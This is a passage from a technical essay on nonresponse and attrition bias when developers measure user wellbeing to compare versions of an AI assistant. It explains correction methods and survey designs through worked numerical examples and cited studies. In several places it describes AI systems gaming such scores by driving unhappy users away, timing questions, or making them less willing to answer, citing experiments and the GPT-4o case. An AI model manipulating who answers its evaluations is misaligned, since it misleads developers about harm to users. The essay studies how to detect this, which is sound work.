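These rules and cases show that regulators take each practice seriously, but they don't measure how common it is or how much it raises ratings. The review rule would not normally apply to a private wellbeing score, because it defines a consumer review as an evaluation published on a site for displaying such evaluations. A developer could therefore survey only contented users for internal purposes without breaking the rule.

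### Evidence for each route

| Route | AI systems | People and institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Excluding people | Shown in Krueger and colleagues' toy news service, but not in the language model experiment or the GPT-4o case | Shown in schools, through suspensions, exemptions and special education |
| Choosing the moment | Not shown in these experiments | Shown in Chicago, where schools held pupils back before a tested grade |
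| Changing the answer | Shown in language models with simulated users; consistent with OpenAI's account of GPT-4o | Shown in Chicago, mostly through test-specific skills and effort |

The best-supported way for a language model to influence its score is to change the answers people give. The evidence that an AI system can exclude people from the sample comes from a much simpler learner. Schools excluded pupils using powers an assistant doesn't have, such as suspending them or granting exemptions. A product team's power is closer to a school's, because it can decide who receives a survey.

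The closest AI case involving timing is the Meta chatbot that increasingly said "bye", but Meta's researchers did not test whether it did so when users were especially pleased.

An assistant could bias a wellbeing survey by making unhappy people less willing to answer while they continue to use it. This route would be the hardest to notice, and neither the AI experiments nor the human cases demonstrate it. The schools kept pupils away from the test, the selective businesses never invited their unhappy customers, and in Krueger and colleagues' simulation, users stopped coming. A developer could detect all of these from records of who was present and who received a question, but could not use those records to distinguish someone who closes the prompt because of how the assistant has treated them from someone who is busy.

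## Statistical corrections applied after the data are collected

After collecting the answers, a developer can try to correct a wellbeing score, but every correction relies on an assumption about the people who didn't answer. Versions A and B of the invented assistant can be used to check each method. Version A has a true mean of 6.2 and an observed mean of 6.70, while version B has a true mean of 6.0 and an observed mean of 6.73.

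Some studies make no correction. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) followed its preregistered plan and analyzed only the 155 of 183 participants who finished. The chatbot group lost about 12 people and the control group about 16. Those similar numbers are mildly reassuring, but the two groups could still have lost different kinds of people.

### Weighting the answers that arrived

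With inverse propensity weighting, the method that Google and TikTok used, the corrected mean is a sum over the people who answered, where *p* is each person's estimated response propensity:

Σ(*Y* / *p*) / Σ(1 / *p*)

Suppose the developer has recorded which of version A's three groups each user belongs to. Of the 700 well users, 70 answered, so each of their answers counts 10 times. Each answer from a low but stable user counts 20 times, and the single answer from a deteriorating user counts 100 times. The weighted mean is (700 × 7 + 200 × 5 + 100 × 3) / 1,000 = 6.2, which is correct.

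That result depends heavily on the one deteriorating user who replied. If that user had answered 6 instead of 3, the estimate would have been 6.5. There is also a 37% chance that none of the 100 deteriorating users would reply, leaving nobody to represent them. At Google, Christakopoulou and colleagues capped their weights to limit this kind of instability.

The correction also depends on what the developer has recorded. If the developer had recorded only whether each user is well, it would combine the low and deteriorating groups, and the estimate would be 6.35. If it had no relevant records, it would assign every user the same propensity of 8.1%, and the weighted mean would stay at 6.70.

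Yildiz and colleagues formally state that the method requires answers to be missing at random (MAR) and every user to have some chance of answering (positivity).

Version B violates positivity because none of its 150 deteriorating users answers. Their propensity is zero, so their weight would be one divided by zero. A program that skipped the empty group would average only the other 850 users and report 6.53. B's score would then be 0.33 points higher than A's corrected score of 6.2, a lead eleven times as large as before the correction. A developer can catch this error by adding up the weights, which should total about 1,000 but here total 850.

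Weighting can also be too reassuring. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) tested whether conversations with AI could reduce hostility between political parties, and found no effect after a week. Of the 1,104 people invited back by then, 924 returned, and the returners were about five years older on average. The researchers weighted them by experimental group, age, gender, enrollment cohort, political extremity and initial warmth towards the other party. The estimate barely changed, and they concluded that selective attrition was not hiding an effect.

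That conclusion is too strong. The weights could correct only for the listed characteristics, which did not include how people felt after the conversation. If someone stayed away because the conversation had annoyed them, the weighting would not distinguish them from anyone else of the same age, gender, group and initial views.

### Predicting the missing scores

Multiple imputation fills the gaps instead of reweighting the answers. The analyst fits a model that predicts scores from recorded data, using the people who answered. The model then generates a plausible score for each missing person, including random variation, and the analyst repeats this to create perhaps 100 completed data sets. The final estimate is the average across those data sets. With *M* data sets, its variance is

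average variance within a data set + (1 + 1/*M*) × variance between data sets

The second part accounts for uncertainty about the missing scores, but only if the prediction model is right.

Multiple imputation needs the same missing-at-random (MAR) assumption as weighting, and it gives the same results on version A. If the developer has recorded which of the three groups each user belongs to, missing users get scores around 7 in the well group, 5 in the low group and 3 in the deteriorating group, so the mean is 6.2. If the developer can't distinguish the groups, the scores imputed for the 919 missing users average 6.70.

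In version B, the model has no deteriorating respondents to learn from, but imputation software can still produce an answer by extrapolating.

| Score the software gives B's 150 deteriorating users | Estimated mean for B |
|---|---|
| 3, by continuing the step down from 7 to 5 | 6.00 |
| 5, the score of the nearest group that answered | 6.30 |
| 6.73, the average of everyone who answered | 6.56 |

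The estimate of 6.00 is right only because the invented scores happen to be evenly spaced. The answers from version B give no reason to prefer it to the other two estimates, both of which would rank B above A.

The choice of variables can matter more than the choice of method. In the MindSpot study, Karin and colleagues estimated the missing people's depression scores with several techniques. Multiple imputation gave 7.6 when it used only initial depression, and 8.8 when it also used the number of lessons completed. A mixed model gave 7.4 and 8.4 with the same variables. Adding lessons completed raised the estimates by 1.0 to 1.2 points, while switching techniques changed them by only 0.2 to 0.4. An AI developer might get a similar benefit from recording how much each person used the assistant before they stopped answering.

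Full-information maximum likelihood makes the same assumption, but instead of filling in missing answers, it fits a model to whatever data each person provided, even if they answered only the first survey. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) used it in a 625-person trial of pausing AI use, in which 85.9% of the treatment group and 74.3% of the control group completed the final survey. If people in the control group left because they were getting lonelier, in ways their earlier answers didn't reveal, the method would make that group look less lonely than it was.

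### Combining two models

Doubly robust estimation combines a prediction model with weighting. Let *m* be the score that the model predicts for a user, and let *R* be 1 if the user answered and 0 if not. The estimate is the average, over all users, of

*m* + *R*(*Y* − *m*) / *p*

A doubly robust estimator has two parts. The first predicts everyone's score. The second measures the prediction errors among people who answered, then weights those errors to represent everyone, using each person's estimated probability of answering. The estimate is correct on average if either the predictions or these probabilities are right.

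For example, suppose the developer knows the right propensities for version A but uses a poor model that predicts 6.70 for everyone. The weighted errors average −0.50, which brings the estimate back to 6.2. If the predictions are right but the propensities are wrong, the errors are zero and the estimate is still 6.2. But if the developer has not recorded the groups, both models are wrong and the estimate is 6.70. For version B's deteriorating users, there are no errors to measure, so the estimate depends entirely on the prediction model's extrapolation.

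Yildiz and colleagues tested these methods on their simulated A/B tests, where the true difference in satisfaction was zero. They used either the users' true traits or distorted versions of them. The table gives the average bias over 5,000 tests and, in brackets, the median error in a single test, both in percentage points.

| Method | True traits | Distorted traits |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 7.1 (7.1) | 7.1 (7.1) |
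| Inverse propensity weighting | 5.7 (5.8) | 5.9 (6.0) |
| Predicting the missing answers | 0.1 (6.1) | 3.0 (10.0) |
| Doubly robust | 0.2 (6.1) | 0.6 (9.6) |
| Adversarial balancing | 2.8 (2.9) | 3.4 (3.4) |

Doubly robust estimation removed nearly all of the bias on average, but a developer runs a particular test only once. In a typical test, its error was 6.1 points with the true traits, little better than making no correction, and 9.6 points with the distorted traits, worse than making no correction. Adversarial balancing chooses weights that make it hard for a classifier to tell respondents from the whole group. It left more bias on average than doubly robust estimation, but gave the smallest error in a typical test.

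Yildiz and colleagues also estimated how the new version affected the people who used it and answered, which is easier because it requires no guesses about people who didn't answer. The best method reweighted the old version's respondents to resemble the new version's, and had a typical error of 1.8 points when given the true traits. For version B, the correct estimate would be zero, because the people who answer under B feel the same as they would have under A. The developer would learn that B's lead was false, but not that B had harmed 50 people.

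### Modeling why people do not answer

Some models allow answers to be missing not at random (MNAR). The best known is Heckman's selection model, which has one equation for the score and another for whether the person answers:

*Y* = *Xβ* + *u*

a person answers if *Zγ* + *v* > 0

The model estimates weights *β* and *γ* for the recorded data *X* and *Z*. The unrecorded influences *u* and *v* follow a joint normal distribution with correlation *r*. If people who feel unexpectedly well are also unexpectedly likely to answer, *r* is positive and the average answer is too high by *r* × σ × λ, where σ is the standard deviation of *u* and λ is a known function of the response propensity. λ shrinks towards zero as the propensity approaches 100%.

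An analyst can fit the model in two steps, first estimating each person's propensity and calculating λ, then including λ as an extra variable in the equation for the score. As Bradley and colleagues explain, *r* drives the correlation between answering and the true score in Meng's identity. The analyst can estimate *r* from incomplete data only because the model assumes a particular distribution.

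The estimate is more credible if *Z* includes a variable that affects whether people answer but not how they feel. Random assignment can create one. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), a survey of professors, randomly varied the incentive offered in each email and the reminders that followed. If people offered a stronger incentive answer more often and report lower scores on average, the extra respondents must have had lower scores.

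An AI developer could randomize reminders in the same way. Suppose 1,000 users of version A get no reminder and another 1,000 get one. The table shows two ways the second group might respond.

| | Response rate | Average answer | Heckman estimate of the true mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 8.1% | 6.70 | – |
| Reminder doubles every user's propensity | 16.2% | 6.70 | 6.70 |
| Reminder raises the three groups' propensities to 19.2%, 12% and 4% | 16.2% | 6.61 | 6.17 |

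In the last row, the average answer falls by 0.10 while λ falls from 1.85 to 1.51, so *r* × σ is about 0.29. Subtracting 0.29 × 1.85 from 6.70 gives 6.17, close to the true mean of 6.2. But with 1,000 users per group, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.5, as large as the bias it corrects.

In the middle row, the reminder brings in twice as many people in the same proportions as before, so the average doesn't change. The model therefore estimates no bias and returns 6.70. The reminder meets Heckman's requirement in both cases, but in the middle row people's behavior doesn't follow the assumed normal distribution.

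The method can also rank the versions incorrectly. If B's deteriorating users ignore the reminder while its other users respond to it as in the last row, the estimate for B is 6.41, which is 0.24 points higher than A's.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of AI companions twice and applied Heckman's correction for attrition between the surveys. The predictors of returning included initial wellbeing, use of the chatbot, age, and the number of tasks a participant had previously had approved on Prolific, a site where people do paid studies. The number of approved tasks is a sensible predictor because it measures how reliably someone completes studies and has no obvious effect on wellbeing. But people who do many paid studies may be short of work or money, which would link the number to wellbeing.

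Without such a variable, the correction depends entirely on the assumed distribution. *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (2026) tested how much this matters by adding a question about internet access to a model of 1,946 online survey answers. The estimated correlation changed by up to 0.03 when the researchers assumed that 65% of people had not answered, and by 0.04 to 0.05 when they assumed 80%. These changes did not overturn the results, but they were larger when more answers were missing, and in version A 92% are missing.

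Repeated requests can serve the same purpose as random reminders. *Correcting Nonresponse Bias Using Panel Data on Data Requests and Responses* (2024) uses them to estimate, for each further request, the average answer of the people who reply only after it. The method requires that a further request doesn't change anyone's answer or make anyone less likely to reply. The first condition is doubtful for wellbeing, because a person's wellbeing may have changed by the time they get another request a week later. The method also can't estimate scores for people who never reply, such as B's deteriorating users.

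Joint models of decline and dropout use each person's earlier answers. One part of the model describes how a person's score changes over time, for example as a straight line with its own slope. The other part describes how that slope affects the risk that the person leaves or stops answering. Fitting the two parts together uses data from people whose scores fell before they stopped answering to predict lower scores for others who stop.

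A joint model needs several rounds of answers, so suppose version A's deteriorating users scored 7 two months ago and 6 last month. Extending that trend gives them a score of 5 now, and A's estimated mean is about 6.4. In version B, the 50 additional deteriorating users scored 7 both times, so their trend is flat and B's estimate is also 6.4. If users had stopped answering after their scores fell in the past, the full model would lower both estimates. It would still have trouble identifying the 50 people B harmed, because their decline began after their last answer.

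### Making the missing scores worse

Pattern-mixture models separate people who answered from people who didn't. If *f* is the share who answered, the true mean is

*f* × (mean of those who answered) + (1 − *f*) × (mean of those who didn't)

The mean of the missing scores can't be calculated from the answers collected, so the analyst has to assume it. In offset adjustment, the analyst fills in the missing scores as if they were missing at random (MAR), makes them worse by a stated amount, and repeats the calculation with larger amounts until the conclusion changes. Readers can then see the assumption and judge whether it is plausible, although the true mean remains unknown.

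In 2021, Goldberg and colleagues reviewed 36 randomized trials that compared a mental-health app with a waiting list or no treatment. None had tested how its result would change if answers were missing not at random (MNAR). Half used multiple imputation or maximum likelihood, which assume MAR. Of the 34 trials that lost participants, only 11 compared attrition between the groups. Six found a difference, and in all six the app group lost more people. Attrition also tended to be more uneven between groups in larger trials, which usually carry the most weight when researchers pool results.

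Goldberg and colleagues then reanalyzed their own trial of a meditation app, which had 343 participants. Final distress scores were missing for 60.1% of the app group and 41.7% of the waiting list. They imputed the missing scores, then made them worse in steps measured in residual standard deviations of the prediction model. Negative values for the app's effect mean less distress.

With no offset, the estimated effect was −0.34 (P = .002). It shrank steadily as the offset grew, to −0.24 at 0.80 standard deviations (P = .03) and −0.20 at 1.10 (P = .08), which was no longer statistically significant. Under a simpler method, which gave every missing person the same change in distress, the benefit lost significance at 0.50. When the researchers gave all the missing people the worst change anyone had reported, the waiting list group did better, but that difference was not significant either (P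 = .08).

The methods give different results because they start from different assumptions. Imputation first assumes that missing app users benefited as much as the app users who answered, then makes their scores worse. The fixed-value method gives missing people in both groups the same change, so it assumes the missing app users got no benefit from the app. The fixed-value assumption seems more cautious for a trial in which 60% of the app group didn't answer.

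Even the 1.10 figure may overstate how robust the result is, because Goldberg and colleagues made the missing scores worse by the same amount in both groups, so much of the change canceled out. If only the missing app users were worse off than predicted, the estimated effect would fall to −0.20 at an offset of about 0.36 standard deviations, by a rough calculation from the published figures. Missing app users could plausibly differ from their group more than missing people on a waiting list do.

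Versions A and B have the same weakness, more severely. Each offset in the table is the number of points by which missing users are worse off than those who answered.

| Offset for A | Offset for B | Adjusted mean for A | Adjusted mean for B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6.70 | 6.73 | B |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 6.24 | 6.27 | B |
| 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.87 | 4.88 | B |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 6.24 | 6.22 | A |
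| 0.55 | 0.79 | 6.20 | 6.00 | A |

B's lead vanishes if its missing users trail its respondents by only about 0.03 points more than A's do. The actual difference, shown in the last row, is about 0.24 points. Using the same offset for both versions would hide this weakness, because B would keep its lead until the missing users were 4.9 points worse off than respondents. An offset adjustment for an A/B test should therefore vary the two versions' offsets separately, especially if one version may discourage unhappy users from answering.

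### Bounds on the true score

A developer can calculate the lowest and highest possible means without assuming anything about the missing users except that their scores would fall between 0 and 10. If all 919 missing users of version A scored 0, its mean would be 0.54, and if they all scored 10, it would be 9.73. Version B's range is 0.51 to 9.76, so B could be as much as 9.2 points worse than A or 9.2 points better. To get a range only one point wide for one version, the developer would need answers from 90% of its users.

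Comparisons between randomly assigned groups can have narrower bounds. Lee (2005), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, developed these bounds to study Job Corps, a US job training program. Researchers could observe wages only for people with jobs, and the training might have affected who had one. A survey has the same problem if the version of an assistant that people are assigned affects who answers.

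Lee's method applies to people who would answer under either version. It assumes monotonicity, meaning that switching versions can change people's willingness to answer in only one direction. If B discourages some users from answering, it can't encourage others. Because users are randomly assigned, the difference in response rates then gives the share of A's respondents who would not have answered under B.

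In the example, 8.1% answered under A and 7.5% under B, so 7.4% of A's respondents, or 6 of the 81, would have been silent under B. The developer doesn't know which 6, so Lee's method tries both extremes:

1. Remove the 6 highest answers from A. The other 75 average 6.68, and B's 6.73 is 0.05 points higher.
2. Remove the 6 lowest answers instead. The other 75 average 6.87, and B is 0.13 points lower.

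The effect of B on people who would answer under either version therefore lies between −0.13 and +0.05, before accounting for chance. This range is about a hundredth as wide as the worst-case range. It includes zero, so B's lead could come entirely from differences in who answered.

However, the true effect of B on all users is −0.2, which is outside Lee's bounds. The bounds are still correct, because the people who would answer under either version feel the same under both. All the harm falls on people who stop answering under B, and the method excludes them. A developer who read the bounds as limits on the effect across all users would conclude that B could do only slight harm.

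Monotonicity may also fail. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) points out that it requires that everyone's willingness to answer change in the same direction. A cheerful assistant could easily make contented users more willing to answer and unhappy users less willing. In *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds*, Okamoto (2023) proposes a weaker version of the assumption because the original is sometimes doubtful, and adds that the bounds are often too wide to be useful even when the original assumption holds.

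The bounds widen as the two groups' response rates diverge. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on how people work with AI, had to remove 23.7% of the control group's results on one task and 29.3% on another. On the first task, the estimated effect was −4.96 and the bounds were −7.01 and −3.34, so the treatment lowered scores at both bounds. On the second, the estimate was +0.77 but the bounds were −1.58 and +1.90, so the direction of the effect is uncertain. The researchers also considered monotonicity less plausible for the second task.

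### Using prior knowledge of response habits

A developer who knows how the chance of responding depends on the answer itself can correct for MNAR data without recording the three groups. If people who feel 7 answer 10% of prompts, people who feel 5 answer 5% and people who feel 3 answer 1%, the developer can weight each answer by the inverse of its response rate. Version A's 81 answers then represent 700, 200 and 100 users, and the estimate is 6.2. These rates are hard to find out because estimating them requires information about the people who don't answer.

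Morandi and Viswanathan tested a version of this idea for thumbs ratings. They used a Bayesian model, which starts with a prior (a range of values considered plausible in advance) and updates it with the data. For their priors, they assumed that about 7% of satisfied users would leave a rating and that dissatisfied users would be about 2.5 times as likely to do so. They let both figures vary by topic and assumed little in advance about how good the system was.

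The test used 10,232 AI replies that GPT-4 had already scored, grouped into 18 topics. Morandi and Viswanathan counted a reply as good if it scored at least 7 out of 10, so the true share of good replies was 62%. They then simulated users who rated some of the replies, with dissatisfied users up to ten times as likely to leave a rating as satisfied ones.

| Method | Estimated quality (true value 62%) |
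|---|---|
| Raw mean of the ratings | 26% |
| Inverse propensity weighting by topic | 38% |
| Bayesian model with one pair of response rates for all topics | 85% |
| Bayesian model with separate rates by topic and vague priors | 30% |
| Bayesian model with priors about response habits | 55% |

Weighting corrected for differences between topics, but not for the higher response rate of dissatisfied users within each topic. These priors would not suit a survey like version A, where the bias is in the opposite direction.

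The model with informative priors did best, but its 95% interval ran from 38% to 72%. In 50 simulations, its intervals always contained the true value and had a median width of about 40 percentage points. An interval that wide can show that a raw score of 26% is far too low, but it can't help a developer choose between two similar versions. A simpler Bayesian model, which assumed that satisfied and dissatisfied users respond equally often within a topic, gave much narrower intervals that missed the true value in all 50 simulations.

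The simpler model also predicted the observed ratings almost as well as the best one, so a developer can't identify the right correction by checking which model fits the feedback.

The feedback was simulated, and the priors resembled the simulator's settings. The simulator drew satisfied users' response rates from a range of 2% to 12%, whose midpoint of 7% was also the center of the prior. Morandi and Viswanathan acknowledge that they calibrated this default on the simulator. When they made satisfied and dissatisfied users equally likely to respond, weighting was off by only 0.2 percentage points, while the Bayesian model was off by 12.5 because its priors still assumed that dissatisfied users respond more.

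In practice, developers would have to take their priors from a dashboard, which shows the number of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings but not how many silent users were satisfied. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest assuming that about half of all replies are good. If thumbs-down ratings are twice as common as thumbs-up, dissatisfied users would then be twice as likely to respond as satisfied users. But if 30% of replies were good, dissatisfied users would be slightly less likely to respond, and if 70% were good, they would be 4.7 times as likely. Morandi and Viswanathan argue that their priors are wide enough to cover this range, but the center of the prior still depends on a guess about reply quality, which the model is supposed to estimate.

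They also recommend calibrating the priors once and reusing them for new versions of a model, as long as the feedback buttons stay the same. This is risky if an optimizer selects the versions, because a new version can change users' response habits without changing the buttons.

Suppose a developer has measured the response rates under version A perfectly and applies them to version B. B's 65 answers of 7 represent 650 users, and its 10 answers of 5 represent 200. If the developer assigns the remaining 150 users to the group that rarely answers, B's estimate is 6.0, which is correct. But if B also encourages users who are doing well to answer 11% of prompts instead of 10%, applying the old rates overcounts those users by 65. B's estimate rises to 6.26, and B again scores higher than A.

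## Collecting the data differently

A developer can replace some of the assumptions behind statistical corrections with data by changing who receives a survey prompt, when it arrives and what happens after someone ignores it.

### A fixed list and random times

On the day a test begins, the developer lists all the users in it and keeps them on the list even if they later leave. A random number generator then picks whom to ask and when, before anyone has talked to the new version. Neither the model nor the product team can change this schedule or see who is due to be asked.

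Survey prompts should go out by phone notification, text message or email, because a prompt shown inside the assistant reaches people only while they are using it. Google's Happiness Tracking Surveys, which Müller and Sedley describe in *HaTS*, appear inside the product. Even if such a survey selects users at random, it can't reach someone who has stopped opening the product.

Surveying users at random times removes the bias that comes from choosing when to ask. In the earlier example, the version that lifted a user's mood after conversations but lowered it the rest of the time would correctly score worse. Sampling people instead of conversations also keeps heavy users from being counted more than once. Ana and Ben would have the same chance of getting a prompt, so an assistant could not change their average of 5.5 by getting either of them to talk more.

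Heavy users can still dominate if the developer compiles the list badly. A list of everyone who opens the assistant on one Tuesday includes every daily user but only about a seventh of those who use it once a week. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) shows that heavy users can make a short test's result differ from what happens after launch, and proposes a resampling method to adjust for this. Listing all existing accounts, including those not used recently, avoids part of the problem from the start.

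People may tire of repeated surveys in a test that lasts months, so the developer can hold back a random part of the list and first survey those people in month three. Survey researchers call this group a refreshment sample. If the people surveyed monthly average 6.9 and the newly surveyed average 6.6, the monthly survey has probably lost some unhappy users, although repeated questions may also have changed how people answer. *Handling Attrition in Longitudinal Studies* (2013) recommends refreshment samples for detecting and correcting dropout, but warns that they do not address other kinds of nonresponse. For example, someone who refuses every survey is missing from both groups.

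Surveying a fixed list of users at random times does not remove the bias caused by refusal. In the 1,000-user example, the developer had already asked everyone, so version B would still score higher than version A, 6.73 to 6.70.

### Two large surveys and a small one

The US vaccine surveys show how much the sampling list and refusals can affect results. The Facebook survey that overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points sampled at random, but only from active Facebook users. Bradley and colleagues also examined the Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, which collected about 75,000 responses per round. It drew households at random from a national address file, but could use only the roughly 81% for which the bureau had an email address or cell phone number. By mid-May 2021, it overestimated uptake by 14 percentage points.

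The Ipsos panel came much closer with about 1,000 answers per round, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds. Ipsos gave tablets and internet access to panel members who had none at home. In March 2021, before any weighting, 35% of its respondents had no education beyond high school, compared with 39% of US adults. The share was 19% in the Facebook survey and 14% in Household Pulse.

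The Census Bureau then weighted its answers so that this group made up the correct 39%, but its estimate of uptake was still wrong. The people who answered must have differed from those who didn't in ways the weights did not cover. The large surveys also did not reliably rank states by uptake. The Facebook survey's ranking correlated only 0.31 with the official ranking in March, though this rose to 0.78 by May.

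The three surveys also used different question wording and weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of recruitment. It does show that a developer might learn more by working hard to get answers from 1,000 randomly chosen users than by collecting 250,000 from whoever responds.

### Going back to people who did not answer

In 1946 Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed double sampling as a way to learn about nonrespondents without pursuing all of them (reprinted as Hansen and Hurwitz, 2004, *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys*). Researchers send everyone a cheap questionnaire, then pursue a random subsample of those who don't reply by a more expensive method. They can use the follow-up answers to estimate the mean for nonrespondents, which a pattern-mixture model would otherwise have to assume.

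In version A, the 919 people who didn't answer average 6.16. If the developer phones a random 100 of them and all 100 answer, the expected estimate is 0.081 × 6.70 + 0.919 × 6.16 = 6.2, which is the true mean. Version B's 925 nonrespondents average 5.94, and the same calculation gives 6.0.

With 100 calls per version, each estimate would have a margin of error of about 0.25 points, so sampling error could hide the difference between the versions. In a large product, about 700 follow-up answers per version would give the developer an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

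Researchers have to choose at random which nonrespondents to follow up with, because pursuing those who seem most likely to reply would repeat the original bias. *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs* discusses surveys that small businesses in effect opt into, and suggests following up with only a random subsample of nonrespondents.

### When some of the subsample also refuse

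Follow-ups rarely get a response from everyone. After about ten weeks of fieldwork, the 2004 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of US adults, had 2,171 people left to pursue. *The Subsampling of Nonrespondents on the 2004 General Social Survey* (Smith, 2006) describes how the researchers randomly selected 1,086 of them and spent about ten more weeks pursuing that group, along with some unfinished interviews. The people they interviewed in this second phase were more likely to be under 65, to work full time and to have high incomes. Smith also reports that two other surveys that made similar efforts got answers from about 40% of their subsamples.

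Suppose a follow-up of version A's nonrespondents gets answers from 50% of the well users, 30% of the low but stable ones and 10% of the deteriorating ones. The table shows the expected estimates.

| Who answers the follow-up | Version A | Version B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| No follow-up | 6.70 | 6.73 | B |
| Everyone | 6.20 | 6.00 | A |
| 50%, 30% and 10% of the three groups | 6.61 | 6.54 | A |
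| The same, but none of B's deteriorating users | 6.61 | 6.68 | B |

In the last row, B's lead is more than twice as large as it was without a follow-up. Smith counts each follow-up answer once for every nonrespondent it represents, and by that method version A's response rate would rise from 8% to 46%. The error, however, would shrink only from 0.50 to 0.41 points.

*Double sampling for informatively missing data* (2022) sets out the conditions that must hold when researchers can't reach the whole subsample. The data they already have must be enough to predict who responds to the follow-up, which means assuming that the remaining gaps are missing at random (MAR). Every group must also have some chance of being reached, which isn't true of B's deteriorating users in the last row. According to the article, the MAR assumption is hard to defend if researchers use the same method of contact twice.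 A developer who believes that unhappy users avoid its pop-ups can't reasonably expect a second pop-up to reach a fair sample of them. A call from an independent research organization has a better chance, especially if users are avoiding anything from the company.

Contacting people through a different channel can raise the response rate substantially. Smith describes two Census Bureau test surveys that used mail, then telephone calls, then visits to a subsample of the households that still hadn't replied. Together they reached a weighted response rate of 95.9%, with the visits contributing 36 percentage points. If a follow-up of version A reached 90% of its subsample, the remaining uncertainty about refusals would span 0.9 points on the 0–10 scale, compared with 9.2 without a follow-up.

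*Subsampling for Non-Response Follow-Up in Social Surveys* (Mather, Boulet and Brennan, 2024) describes a cheaper design that Statistics Canada tried in two rounds of the Canadian Social Survey. Each round began with two weeks of online answers. For the next four weeks, interviewers telephoned a random 75% of nonrespondents in 2022 and 50% in 2024, while the others still got letters, emails and texts. Late respondents in the telephoned group also represented people who weren't called but would have answered if they had been. In simulations, this kept the bias from growing as the share of people telephoned fell, but it couldn't make the bias smaller than calling every nonrespondent would have.

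### Tracing people who left

The same method works for attrition if the developer kept users who left on its list. *Estimated mortality on HIV treatment among active patients* (Holmes, Sikazwe and colleagues, 2018) shows how much difference the method can make. The study started with 165,464 patients in Zambia, of whom 28,111 were more than 90 days late for an appointment. The researchers picked 2,892 of these late patients at random. Health workers tried at least three times to find each one, searching records, telephoning, and traveling by bicycle, motorcycle or bus.

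The tracers found out whether the patient was alive in 75% of these cases, and about 17% of those patients had died. Adding these results to the clinics' own records raised estimated two-year mortality from 1.9% to 7.0%. The increase varied widely between clinics and was 23-fold at one, so the uncorrected records would have been a poor guide to which clinics did best.

The share of lost patients who died could be from about 13%, if none of the remaining quarter had died, to about 38%, if all of them had. Wellbeing would be harder to trace than death, because a relative can report that someone died but can't fill in their questionnaire.

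Patients lost to follow-up do not always fare worse than those who stay. *Correcting mortality estimates among children and youth on antiretroviral therapy* covers two groups of young patients in southern Africa. Mortality among lost patients was slightly higher in the group that researchers traced, but lower in the group whose outcomes came from linked health records. The groups came from different places, so the results don't conflict, but a developer couldn't assume which way losing users would bias its own data.

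### Paying people at random

A developer can also offer a random half of its users a payment for answering the survey and compare the two halves' answers. Random assignment makes the halves alike at the start, so their average answers should be the same, apart from chance, if willingness to answer is unrelated to the answers themselves. This test needs no information about the people who don't respond.

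*Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with incentives in a survey about work during Norway's first COVID-19 lockdown. Norway's statistics agency randomly selected 10,000 adults and invited 92% of them to answer online. It also randomized their chance of winning a prepaid card worth about $110, from 0% to 10%. Of those with no chance of a card, 45.7% answered, compared with 51.6% of those with a 7% or 10% chance.

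In the unpaid group, 7.5% of respondents had applied for unemployment benefits, compared with 10.4% in the high-payment group. If everyone who would answer without a payment would also answer with one, the gap comes from the extra people whom the payment brought in. The share of these reluctant respondents who had applied is

(0.516 × 10.4% − 0.457 × 7.5%) / (0.516 − 0.457) ≈ 33%

Dutz and colleagues themselves estimate 32% from unrounded data, with a standard error of about 12 points. The easy and reluctant respondents did not differ significantly in age, gender, schooling or immigrant status, so weighting by those characteristics would not have revealed the problem.

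The agency could also link everyone it invited to tax and employment registers, so the researchers knew the true averages. Higher payments made the error larger. Average monthly earnings before the lockdown were $3,096, but unpaid respondents averaged about $570 more and respondents in the high-payment group about $930 more. Weighting by personal characteristics often made the errors worse. In the high-payment group, weighting raised the error in the share of people who had lost their jobs from 2.1 to 4.6 percentage points.

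Offering payment at random can supply the variable that a selection model such as Heckman's needs, because chance alone decides who gets the offer. The model then uses the difference between answers given with and without the offer to estimate the answers of people who still haven't responded. This failed badly in Norway, where a Heckman model put employment before the lockdown at 83% when the true figure was 57%.

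Dutz and colleagues traced the failure to two kinds of nonrespondent. Some people saw the invitation but didn't think it was worth their time, and a payment persuades them to respond. Others never saw the invitation, and a reminder reaches them.

| Group | Share of people | Average monthly earnings before lockdown |
|---|---|---|
| Answered before the last major reminder, even unpaid | 38% | $3,746 |
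| Answered before it only if offered a high payment | 5% | $6,766 |
| Answered only after it, even unpaid | 7% | $3,244 |
| Did not answer even with a high payment | 48% | About $2,100 |

The last figure follows from the others and the registers. The people attracted by the payment earned far more than average, though the estimate for them is imprecise, and those who never answered earned much less. A model that relied only on the payment therefore adjusted the estimate in the wrong direction.

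Reminders moved the estimates in the right direction, which gives some support to the method in *A Survey Selection Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024). The method estimates nonrespondents' answers by extending the difference between early and late respondents. It requires no randomization, but it relies on that trend continuing among nonrespondents.

Dutz and colleagues built a model that uses both payments and reminders. Together with the agency's survey experts, they chose to assume that 40% of people never saw an invitation. The model's ranges contained the true value for five of six outcomes. When the researchers added an assumption to narrow the ranges, the model estimated earnings before the lockdown at $4,171 to $4,376. The true figure was $3,096, and the uncorrected average among unpaid respondents was closer to it, at $3,666. Random payments are therefore more dependable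 for detecting nonresponse bias than for removing it.

An AI developer should randomize payments and reminders separately within each version, since a new version may change who responds to either. A difference between paid and unpaid answers would be a warning sign of bias. Finding no difference would not prove that the score is sound, because users of version B whose wellbeing is declining might not respond to any payment or reminder, and the survey would then miss their decline.

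### Burden, privacy and careless answers

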